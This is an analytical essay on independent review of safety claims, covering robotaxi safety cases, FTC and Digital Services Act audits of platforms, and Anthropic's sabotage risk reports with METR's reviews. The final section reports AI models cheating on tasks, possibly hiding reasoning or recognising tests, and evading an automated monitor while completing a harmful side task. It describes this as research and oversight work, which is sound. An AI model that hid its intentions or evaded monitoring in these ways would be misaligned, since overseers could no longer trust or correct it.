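The American standards organisation UL already has a voluntary standard for such an assessment. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists hazards, design problems and common mistakes that developers must consider, and they must justify leaving out any required topic. The list serves much the same purpose as the list of hazards that a British nuclear peer reviewer draws up before reading the case. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe a road test.

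Under UL 4600, the developer audits itself to confirm that it has followed the standard. An independent assessor then judges whether the safety case covers what it should, whether its arguments are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. The assessor may be an employee if the developer gives them enough independence. The developer must also choose "safety performance indicators", measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case stopped being true. For instance, if a case assumes that cars will yield to emergency vehicles, the developer should count the times they fail to.

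Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, has published more than most developers about its internal review. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo, describes the company's safety case and separates the quality of the argument from the quality of the driving. Reviewers must therefore judge whether the company chose the right criteria as well as whether the system met them.

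*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), also from Waymo, describes how the company decides whether to release new software. Staff check each candidate release against criteria that include predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. They estimate the risk that remains, and senior leaders decide whether it is acceptable. Because every major release goes through this review, Waymo examines its system far more often than an approval authority could.

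The weakness of Waymo's safety governance is that the executives who decide, from engineering and product as well as safety, all work for a company that earns money by expanding the service. They know the system well, but they are not outside the line of management that wants approval. Published papers describe a method, but outsiders would need the safety case itself to judge how strictly Waymo applies it.

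### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

NHTSA's standing order then required a company to report such a crash within a day of learning of it, and to file an update ten days after that. Cruise filed both reports but left out the dragging. More than 100 of its employees already knew about it when company representatives met regulators the day after the crash, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The representatives planned to rely on a video to show what had happened. They did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may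 have kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software that had made the car pull over. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to a federal consent order over its incomplete reports. It paid $1.5 million and had to give NHTSA a corrective action plan for complying with the standing order. The consent order had a two-year term, with an option for a third year. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report and paid $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months into the consent order.

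An approval authority might not have found the software fault, because someone would have had to think of a pedestrian trapped under the car and test what the car did next. The incomplete reports are a more serious problem for the American system, because NHTSA had not read a safety case before launch and depended on what Cruise told it afterwards. Regulation 185 would have some of the same weakness, because its monitoring also relies on manufacturers' reports. But an authority that had already examined the safety case would at least know how the car was supposed to behave after a collision, and could ask whether it had behaved that way.

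NHTSA has since made reporting less demanding. In 2025 it extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five. In a March 2026 notice on continuing the reports, NHTSA (2026) described its changes as reducing burdens and "sharpening the focus on safety critical information". The longer deadline gives companies more time to get their accounts right, and the Cruise reports were incomplete rather than late. Consumer Reports wants companies to also report whether the car was outside its intended operating conditions, whether a remote employee was helping it, and how many miles the fleet had driven.

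### Waymo's recalls and the freeways

Recalls work differently when the product is software and the manufacturer operates the cars. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles that could hit gates and chains across a road. It had installed the correction months earlier, so the recall mainly put the defect and the remedy on the public record. A robotaxi company can update its whole fleet, whereas many owners of ordinary cars never bring them in for a recall repair.

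A quick software update does not always fix the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported repeated violations, including some after Waymo changed the software to prevent them. The recall system had no independent reviewer to test the repair before Waymo relied on it, so the school district's cameras recorded the failures on the road, with children nearby.

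On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that several cars had entered a closed construction area and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept carrying passengers on city streets. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

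Without a fix, the practical protection is to keep cars away from the danger, which a fleet operator can do by closing a route or parking the vehicles. A state that issues permits can require this. California restricted the cars in both the Cruise and the freeway cases, using a power over a company's permission to operate that NHTSA does not have. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, could weaken that power. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles but aims to replace the current state-by-state rules. Unless it gave NHTSA an equally fast way to suspend a service, the United States would lose the part of its system that worked best in these two cases.

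### What Waymo's crash figures can settle

The main evidence for the American approach is that Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. According to Fortune, the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Waymo made the comparison itself and chose the human benchmark. That choice affects the result because crash rates differ between cities and types of road, and people do not report every minor crash. But the standing order requires Waymo to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check Waymo's side of the comparison. An error in the benchmark would have to be very large to cancel a difference of 82%. The figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars have caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same roads, and a regulator that had delayed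 the cars for years would have been responsible for the extra injuries.

Deaths are harder to compare. About 1.2 Americans die in traffic for every 100 million miles driven, so average human driving over the same distance would involve roughly three deaths. With so few expected, even a large difference in the rate of fatal crashes could be hard to detect.

The figures also cover only crashes. By Waymo's account, the cars that drove into the freeway closure hit nobody, so they would not add to the count of injury crashes, even though a car trying to pass a police roadblock at freeway speed is obviously dangerous. The results also do not apply to the industry as a whole. A competitor with weaker software and a less careful internal review could launch under the same federal rules, and NHTSA would have no crash record for it until its cars had been on the road.

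## Online platforms: audits required by regulators and reports on what was fixed

A social network or search engine can launch without a regulator's approval, much as a US robotaxi service can start without federal approval of its driving system. Once they are operating, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly checks of the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Each company must assess its own risks, pay an outside auditor to check its compliance, and answer the auditor's criticisms in writing. The United States tried something similar earlier, through orders against individual companies.

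A platform's risk assessment falls short of a full safety case. The company has to identify the serious risks of its service, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights, and take reasonable measures against them, but it does not have to show that the remaining risk is below an agreed level. The assessment still passes from the company's own staff to an outside assessor and then a regulator, as a safety case does. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires a remedial-action report that the public can read, which makes the platforms a useful precedent now that Illinois law requires a yearly audit of frontier AI developers.

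### What PwC tested at Facebook

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, issued an order against Facebook after accusing it of misleading users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

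Facebook's managers wrote the standard that PwC applied. In a letter to FTC staff, Facebook (2015) described its programme as nine "assertions", or general claims about how it protected privacy, supported by 61 controls, which PwC tested. A privacy team drawn from several of the company's departments reviewed the risks each year. Facebook also relied on designated people in its engineering and product teams to raise problems, so some internal reviewers worked in the teams whose products they were watching.

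Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes PwC's opinion for the two years to 11 February 2017. PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that the company protected users' information.

During those two years, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data about its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. According to a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2019), both the researcher and the firm confirmed this to Facebook within days of a press report. Facebook told them to delete the data. In June 2016 the researcher also told Facebook that he had sold the firm personality profiles of about 30 million users, along with much of the underlying data. PwC signed its favourable report ten months later.

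### Why the assessments missed it

Soon after the scandal broke, the lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) that Facebook and Google had both chosen a type of audit that starts from management's own claims. The assessor looks for evidence that the company does what it says, but does not assess whether those claims cover enough. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this to a high jumper designing the bar, clearing it and receiving a certificate. FTC privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or failed to disclose, and an audit based on the company's claims will rarely find those.

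The Department of Justice (2019) filed a complaint against Facebook, which settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the complaint, Facebook told its assessor, PwC, that it had controls to detect misuse by outside developers, but it generally gave developers access to user data without screening them first. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not read the policy. When Facebook caught developers breaking its rules, it based the punishment partly on how much money they brought in. It did not tell PwC about this practice, and none of the assessments mentioned it.

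Facebook's silence only partly excuses PwC. An assessor testing a control against misuse could have asked for a list of the misuse Facebook knew about and checked how the company had dealt with each case. A complete list would have included Cambridge Analytica by the summer of 2016.

PwC did raise a relevant warning in its first assessment, in 2013. Facebook required makers of phones and other devices to go through a certification process before they could retrieve users' data, but it gave PwC little evidence that it checked what they told it. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that Facebook then replaced this control with one that only required manufacturers to agree to its data policy, and PwC's later tests of the new control found no exceptions. The warning disappeared from the assessments, although Facebook had not started checking the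 manufacturers. The 2012 order did not require Facebook to publish a reply to the warning, and such a reply might have drawn attention to the change.

The FTC received these reports and had the power to ask about them. Its staff wrote to Facebook after the 2015 and 2017 assessments to ask whether PwC had covered the companies Facebook had acquired. The agency reopened its investigation in March 2018 because of press coverage. PwC also assessed Google, and reported in 2012 that it maintained a comprehensive privacy programme. The FTC acted against Google that year after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser.

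In June 2019 PwC gave Facebook a very different report, described in The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC could not complete its work, but said it would have concluded that the privacy controls were not effective enough. It found that Facebook did not properly authorise developers and lacked an adequate process for handling privacy incidents. The Justice Department's complaint dates the lack of screening to years before 2017, so it is more likely that PwC looked harder at developers after the scandal drew attention to them than that the controls had deteriorated since 2017.

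### The 2019 order

Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted new terms, which took effect in April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) now requires the assessor to identify gaps and weaknesses, describe the specific evidence behind each finding, and explain why that evidence is sufficient. No finding may rely primarily on what management says. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, and the assessor must give the FTC any working document within ten days of a request, without claiming confidentiality.

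The order also created a privacy committee on Facebook's board, made up of directors who are not executives or employees. The committee meets the assessor every quarter, partly without management present. Facebook cannot appoint or remove an assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees, and an FTC official must approve the choice. After each assessment, managers must show the committee how they plan to fix the problems. Facebook must also do a privacy review before launching any new or modified product, and write a fuller report if the risk is material.

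The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies. According to the FTC, a false certification exposes him to civil and criminal penalties. But the order lets him rely on his own knowledge, certificates from subordinates, and summaries of privacy reviews and incidents. It does not require him to consult the assessor's report, so his certification rests mainly on information from inside the company.

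The new duties produced a more critical report. Facebook, later renamed Meta, hired the consulting firm Protiviti to do the assessment. According to Insurance Journal (2023), Protiviti's July 2021 report found "gaps and weaknesses" in the programme and said that "substantial additional work is required". The FTC cited the report in 2023 when it proposed stricter terms, including a ban on making money from children's data. Meta replied that it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme.

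Acting on the finding has been much harder for the FTC than obtaining it. In its *Order to Show Cause*, the FTC asked Meta to explain why the agency should not change the 2020 terms, and Meta went to court to stop the proceedings. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing in April 2026 over whether the case could go ahead. That was nearly five years after Protiviti's report. The 2020 order requires repair plans but sets no date for completing the repairs.

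### Article 37, from audit to reply

The DSA sets a deadline for the company's reply to an audit and makes the reply public. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the relevant part of the law. Articles 34 and 35 require a very large platform to assess its risks at least once a year and reduce them. Article 41 requires it to have compliance officers who are independent of its operations and whose head reports directly to top management. These officers check that the company has identified and dealt with its risks, and they organise the outside audit.

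Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays an auditor at least once a year. The auditor must have no conflict of interest. It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

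The auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If it cannot reach an opinion on some obligation, it has to explain why. Any opinion that is not fully positive must come with "operational recommendations", which are specific steps towards compliance and a recommended timetable for taking them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds report templates and rules on audit methods.

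The platform must then adopt an audit implementation report within one month of receiving the recommendations. For each recommendation, it must either set out what it will do or explain why it won't follow it and describe any other steps it has taken to correct the breach. The platform sends both reports to the regulators and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit.

| | FTC order of 2019 | DSA, Article 37 |
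|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Facebook, if its privacy committee and an FTC official approve | The platform |
| Who can replace the assessor? | Facebook, with the same approvals | The platform |
| How often is the assessment? | Every two years, after a first report covering 180 days | At least once a year |
| What must the company do about a criticism? | Present a repair plan to its privacy committee | Publish what it will do, or why it refuses |
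| When must it reply? | At the committee's review of the assessment or its next meeting | Within one month of receiving the recommendations |

Google's second audit covered the 12 months to 31 May 2025, and the accounting firm EY finished it on 27 August, according to Google's implementation report (2025). Google's reply was therefore due in late September, and publication in late November. By the September deadline, almost four months of the next audit year had passed. Even a fix made by then would be in place for only about two-thirds of that year, so an auditor may need a second year to establish whether it worked.

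A remedial-action report has some value even when the company declines to act. A DSA platform publishes its refusal, unlike a British nuclear manager answering an internal letter of concern. If the regulator later finds a breach, the company cannot easily claim that it did not know about the problem.

### X's risk assessment, 2024 to 2025

X, formerly Twitter, received the most critical of the first audits. It had hired FTI Consulting, whose report is on X's website as *Independent Audit* (2024). John Albert of the University of Amsterdam, who followed the findings through the next year's documents, reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) that FTI gave X negative opinions on parts of both its risk assessment and its measures to reduce risk. No other platform received a negative opinion in either area.

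FTI complained mainly that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. The DSA names these factors. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way of reducing risk, without considering that leaving the posts up could also create risk.

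X declined to carry out these recommendations. In its first implementation report, it gave three reasons: the European Commission was already investigating the same duties, the law was unclear, and the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. These reasons have some force for the speech policy, where reasonable people could disagree about what the law requires. They are much weaker for the missing assessment of data risks, because X could have handed over a document that it said existed, whatever the Commission decided.

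X then replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm, whose audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025). Within a year of FTI's negative finding, the audit by BDO (2025) reached no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. It therefore did not establish whether X had corrected the faults, although X had refused to make the recommended changes.

X broke no rule by changing auditors. Changing auditors regularly can protect their independence, and some other EU audit laws require it. But Article 37 lets a platform dismiss a critical auditor without anyone's approval. Under terms like those of the FTC's 2019 order, X would have needed the consent of independent directors and a regulator to make the change. The EU could add that safeguard to the DSA, or require a new auditor to report on every recommendation that its predecessor left open.

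### Results across the platforms

The first audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 platforms and search engines. KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of these audits, reported that only Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, had no negative findings. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the second round appeared in late November and early December 2025, except for the audits of Temu and one pornography site.

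Eighteen of the 19 companies failed on at least one point, but only one, X, failed on risk assessment or mitigation. Auditors were evidently willing to criticise the clients who paid them, though much less so on the DSA's broadest duties, which have no settled benchmark and matter most for comparison with a safety case.

KPMG (2026) compared the opinions in the two rounds:

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
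|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes the decline in negative opinions as a steady improvement, but its figures apparently leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion, since each column adds up to 100%. This could make the trend look better than it is. Suppose auditors give 100 opinions in one year, 11 of them negative. If they withhold an opinion the next year on five of the duties that had failed, and nothing else changes, the negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, even though no platform has fixed anything. Some of the actual decline probably reflects real repairs, but the percentages alone don't show how much.

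### How deep the audits went

According to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), outsiders have long doubted the data that platforms publish about themselves, and these doubts led to calls for independent verification. Daniel Holznagel, a legal scholar who read most of the first audits, concluded that they verified too little. His main examples in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) are EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube.

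Albert's first objection is that auditors reach no conclusion on some provisions. EY gave none on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating them. EY argued that the investigations might turn up significant contrary evidence that it had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends withholding conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them.

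This fear is understandable, but EY could have reported what its own evidence showed and noted that an investigation was under way. FTI did issue opinions on X during an investigation. EY acknowledged that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle. If auditors follow the industry's advice, opening an investigation removes an independent check on the duties that worry the regulator, and appeals could extend the gap for years.

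Holznagel also found that EY avoided interpreting the law. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY wrote in its assurance report that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's responsibility. The DSA, for example, requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook took "frequently" to mean seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. EY recorded Facebook's definitions but never explained why any of them might be inadequate.

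The Commission's rules give the auditors some support, since they tell auditors to draw on information from the platform, including its benchmarks, when setting their criteria. Holznagel replies that a benchmark measures compliance but does not determine what the law means. If it did, the auditor would be testing the company against the company's own reading of the DSA, the same fault Gray found in the American assessments. EY's approach did at least make Facebook's definitions public, so regulators and critics can challenge them.

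The dispute over testing is partly about the term "substantive" testing, which means looking at what the service actually does. KPMG found that auditors tested most duties this way, alone or combined with checks on procedures. In one such test, EY inspected a submission through Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and confirmed that an acknowledgement went out. Holznagel wanted auditors to send large numbers of reports and measure the response. Both tests count as substantive, but only the larger one would show how often the system fails.

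Auditors were most cautious about algorithms. For YouTube, EY inspected documentation and code to check that the main factors in the recommendation system matched Google's public description. It gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, saying they may contain biases or behave in unintended ways. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. The possibility of unintended behaviour is a reason to test such a system more, even though no auditor can guarantee how it will behave. The Commission's rules require tests of algorithms only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts", so an auditor who asks few questions may never have to run them.

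Auditors were equally cautious about risk assessments. A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not name any feature that the company had failed to assess. A platform could satisfy such a recommendation by writing a policy and training its staff, and still go on launching risky features.

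FTI's audit of X is evidence that an auditor can go further under the existing law. For instance, FTI applied readability tests to X's terms of service and disclosed the benchmark it used. Holznagel allows that X may have complied less than the other platforms. That would explain some of the extra findings, but not FTI's willingness to reach conclusions where the large accounting firms did not.

### What the Commission has done with the audits

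According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission and national authorities can consider audit results when they supervise platforms. The auditors cannot order a platform to do anything, but the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act (DSA).

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first major fine under the law, €120 million against X for breaching transparency duties. It had opened formal proceedings in December 2023, eight months before FTI completed the first audit, so the audit cannot have prompted the case. The Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings. When it issued the fine, it had not yet decided whether X had also breached its duties on risk assessment and mitigation, the subject of FTI's most serious criticisms. It also had not formally said whether auditors may withhold opinions during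 an investigation.

Officials may have used the audits less visibly, to choose which documents to request or which staff to question. For example, the Commission can demand the data risk assessment that X said it had but did not show its auditor, FTI. It can fine X if the response is incomplete or misleading.

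## Anthropic and OpenAI: reviewers inside AI companies

In October 2025 Anthropic published a risk report, which sets out its argument about how much risk its models pose, along with one review by its own employees and another by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but the Digital Services Act requires something similar of large platforms. Both sets of reviewers judged the same argument, so readers can compare what each contributed. OpenAI gave outsiders much less information when it shelved a model in September 2026 after its own safety tests.

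### The argument about Claude Opus 4

In these reports, "sabotage" means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The term excludes deliberate misuse by people and lesser faults such as flattery. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". The company gave no probability because it did not think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on one.

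*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that it avoids the term "safety case" because it does not argue that the risk is below a level set in advance. Having no such level removed the temptation to bend the evidence to meet it, but it also gave the reviewers no threshold to check against. They could only say whether they agreed that the risk was very low.

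Anthropic made three main claims about Opus 4. The model makes too many mistakes to be reliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks. It is also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes an initial plan to build three separate arguments, each sufficient alone: that the model was too weak to do serious damage, that it would not try to, and that the company would stop it. The plan failed because current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, tests could not rule out rare lapses in a model's behaviour, and no leading developer had all the monitoring it would need. The safety case therefore combined the arguments. If a model is clumsy and usually well-behaved,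 even incomplete monitoring should catch it before it does much harm.

They applied this reasoning to nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, asking how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult each act would be. Opus 4 could easily do poor work on purpose, but it would have to do so very often to hold back safety research, which would require a persistent goal. Corrupting a few crucial experiments would require only rare acts, but also great skill, which Anthropic thought the model lacked.

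A model could leak company secrets onto the internet without much skill or repeated attempts. Anthropic considered this the least well-defended route, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe. In a small test, Opus 4 came across documents exposing serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company and leaked nothing in 110 runs. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because even if the runs were independent, a model that leaked once in every 37 runs on average would have about a 5% chance of passing.

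### Two reviews of one report

Anthropic's internal reviewers belong to its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, where "alignment" means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Two members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the team's review.

| | Alignment Stress-Testing Team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to Anthropic | Employees | A nonprofit with no financial relationship to the company |
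| What they saw | The same information as the authors | The unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data, and answers from staff in writing and on calls |
| What they did | Checked the facts and did their own analysis of many results | Criticised the argument and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions |
| Verdict on the risk | Agreed with the authors | Agreed with the authors |

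According to Bowman, the internal team disagreed with some of the report's framing. Bowman and colleagues write that both reviews raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. Neither account lists the internal team's individual objections. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three "significant" issues and nine minor ones, none serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

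METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about reasoning that a model does not write down. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic expected a scheming model to reveal its scheming there. METR replied that a model might hide a bad goal without writing out a plan, either naturally or because training had taught it to. It might also recognise a test without writing that down, and behave well only for the test. METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison a future model's training data. Either might be easy if the company took no precautions.

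One of the minor issues concerned cheating, in which a model finds a way to earn a reward during training without doing the task. Anthropic penalised the cheating it caught, which could have taught Opus 4 either to stop cheating or to hide it better. To find out which, Anthropic compared how often an automated checker flagged the model's written reasoning and comments with how often it flagged the full record, including the code. Anthropic expected flags on the reasoning to fall faster if the model were learning to hide its cheating, but both rates fell together. METR was not convinced, because it is unclear how the two rates should change when a model learns to hide its cheating.

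METR also thought Anthropic had overstated its evidence from "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a hidden flaw. Anthropic's auditors had found the planted flaws, but METR pointed out that these were common and easy to trigger. Finding them is weak evidence that the auditors would notice a rare or subtle flaw.

METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had caused no such trouble. Its agreement with the internal team is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because METR received a draft of the team's review soon after starting its own. The draft also let METR see what the internal reviewers had left out.

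### A wrong answer on the checklist

Much of Anthropic's case depended on being able to read the model's reasoning. In one test, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making an automated monitor suspicious. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Opus 4 never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the side task even after Anthropic told it not to. It succeeded in 17% of runs when it answered without extended reasoning, and in 26% when it had a private space for notes.

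This protection weakens if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, since the model may learn to leave them out. METR therefore included this point in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the model's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that its answer might be wrong.

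Anthropic acknowledges "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It revised parts of the report and says that working with METR sped up changes in its practices. It had moved away from this kind of training in its newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

This is the pilot's clearest example of an outside reviewer finding something that the company's own checks had missed. The Stress-Testing Team had the same information as the authors, but that did not help when colleagues had misunderstood what the training involved. METR found the error by writing down an unstated assumption as a question and then asking for the evidence. An internal team could do the same, so the episode supports using the checklist at least as much as hiring an outsider.

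METR had few ways to check Anthropic's other answers. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, although the argument that the two models were similar relied on them. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but by the time it finished it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers.

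METR cautioned that it had to assume good faith for many claims, and that its current practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. It also stressed that it had criticised Anthropic's case without building its own, which it later did in its Frontier Risk Report. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness, because they too started from the company's claims. METR went further than PwC by challenging whether Anthropic's claims covered enough, but a developer willing to lie could probably still have misled it.

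### What Anthropic changed and what it left open

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, about twice as many as the final version. Anthropic resolved some by revising the report and others by explaining itself to METR. A few of the objections in the final version were new.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but published without waiting. Their summary does not identify the concerns they rejected. The Digital Services Act would have required a platform to answer each recommendation and give reasons for any refusal.

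Anthropic's closest equivalent to a remedial-action report is an appendix listing ten projects that would reduce the risk or strengthen the evidence. The company estimated that automated monitoring of most internal use, with the power to interrupt a model, could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. It described the list as mainly a guide to internal priorities and set no deadlines. Writing the report also revealed problems nobody had been tracking. Bowman mentions a weakness in file permissions that mattered to two or three of the nine routes.

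The pilot took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. By the time Anthropic published the report, the company had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it did not cover. Both were better at recognising tests, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to writing a risk report for every future model that advances the frontier.

### Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed twice

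Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and this time the company wrote it to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic planned to publish it shortly after launching the model. It covered eight routes to catastrophe, but no longer included leaks of company secrets, the least well defended route according to the pilot.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the version dated 11 February. METR sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later, received a revised report on 3 March and wrote an updated review. It agreed both times that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its views on Anthropic's four main claims hardly changed:

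| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Anthropic's alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
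| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious sabotage very difficult | Agree | Agree |

After the revision, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of bad goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, when other stages could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not stated clearly, in testable terms, what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

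METR kept two larger objections. It still doubted the alignment tests because Opus 4.6 might recognise them as artificial, and it had seen misbehaviour that made it suspect the tests had missed other problems. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The increase is uncertain because METR had not checked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models.

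METR's remaining large objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better software and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR noted that three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. An outsider cannot tell which happened without a fuller account of those conversations.

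### Redactions and the right to veto

Anthropic gave METR the full text of both sabotage reports and asked it to comment on the passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public versions. METR considered whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the removals were accurate, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any removed passage affected METR's own disagreements.

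The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that operational security was also a reason for the public safety redaction. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little harm. Overall, it judged that disclosing the redacted passages would have hurt Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

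This arrangement gives readers some assurance that a company is not redacting its worst evidence to hide it, but it does not cover information that was never in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR dropped or downgraded several objections because of answers the public cannot read. In one reply, Anthropic disclosed errors in an experiment on the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed, and said the true result was probably less worrying than the published one. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

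Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. It did not, and METR changed only the wording of one minor issue to protect confidential information. METR was free to say publicly that it was conducting a review, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact a review but not block it. Until then, an outside reviewer under such an agreement has less freedom to publish than the auditors of large platforms in Europe, which must release their auditors' reports.

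### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, according to METR's summary of the two reviews. A reviewer deciding whether to allow the release would not have had that evidence.

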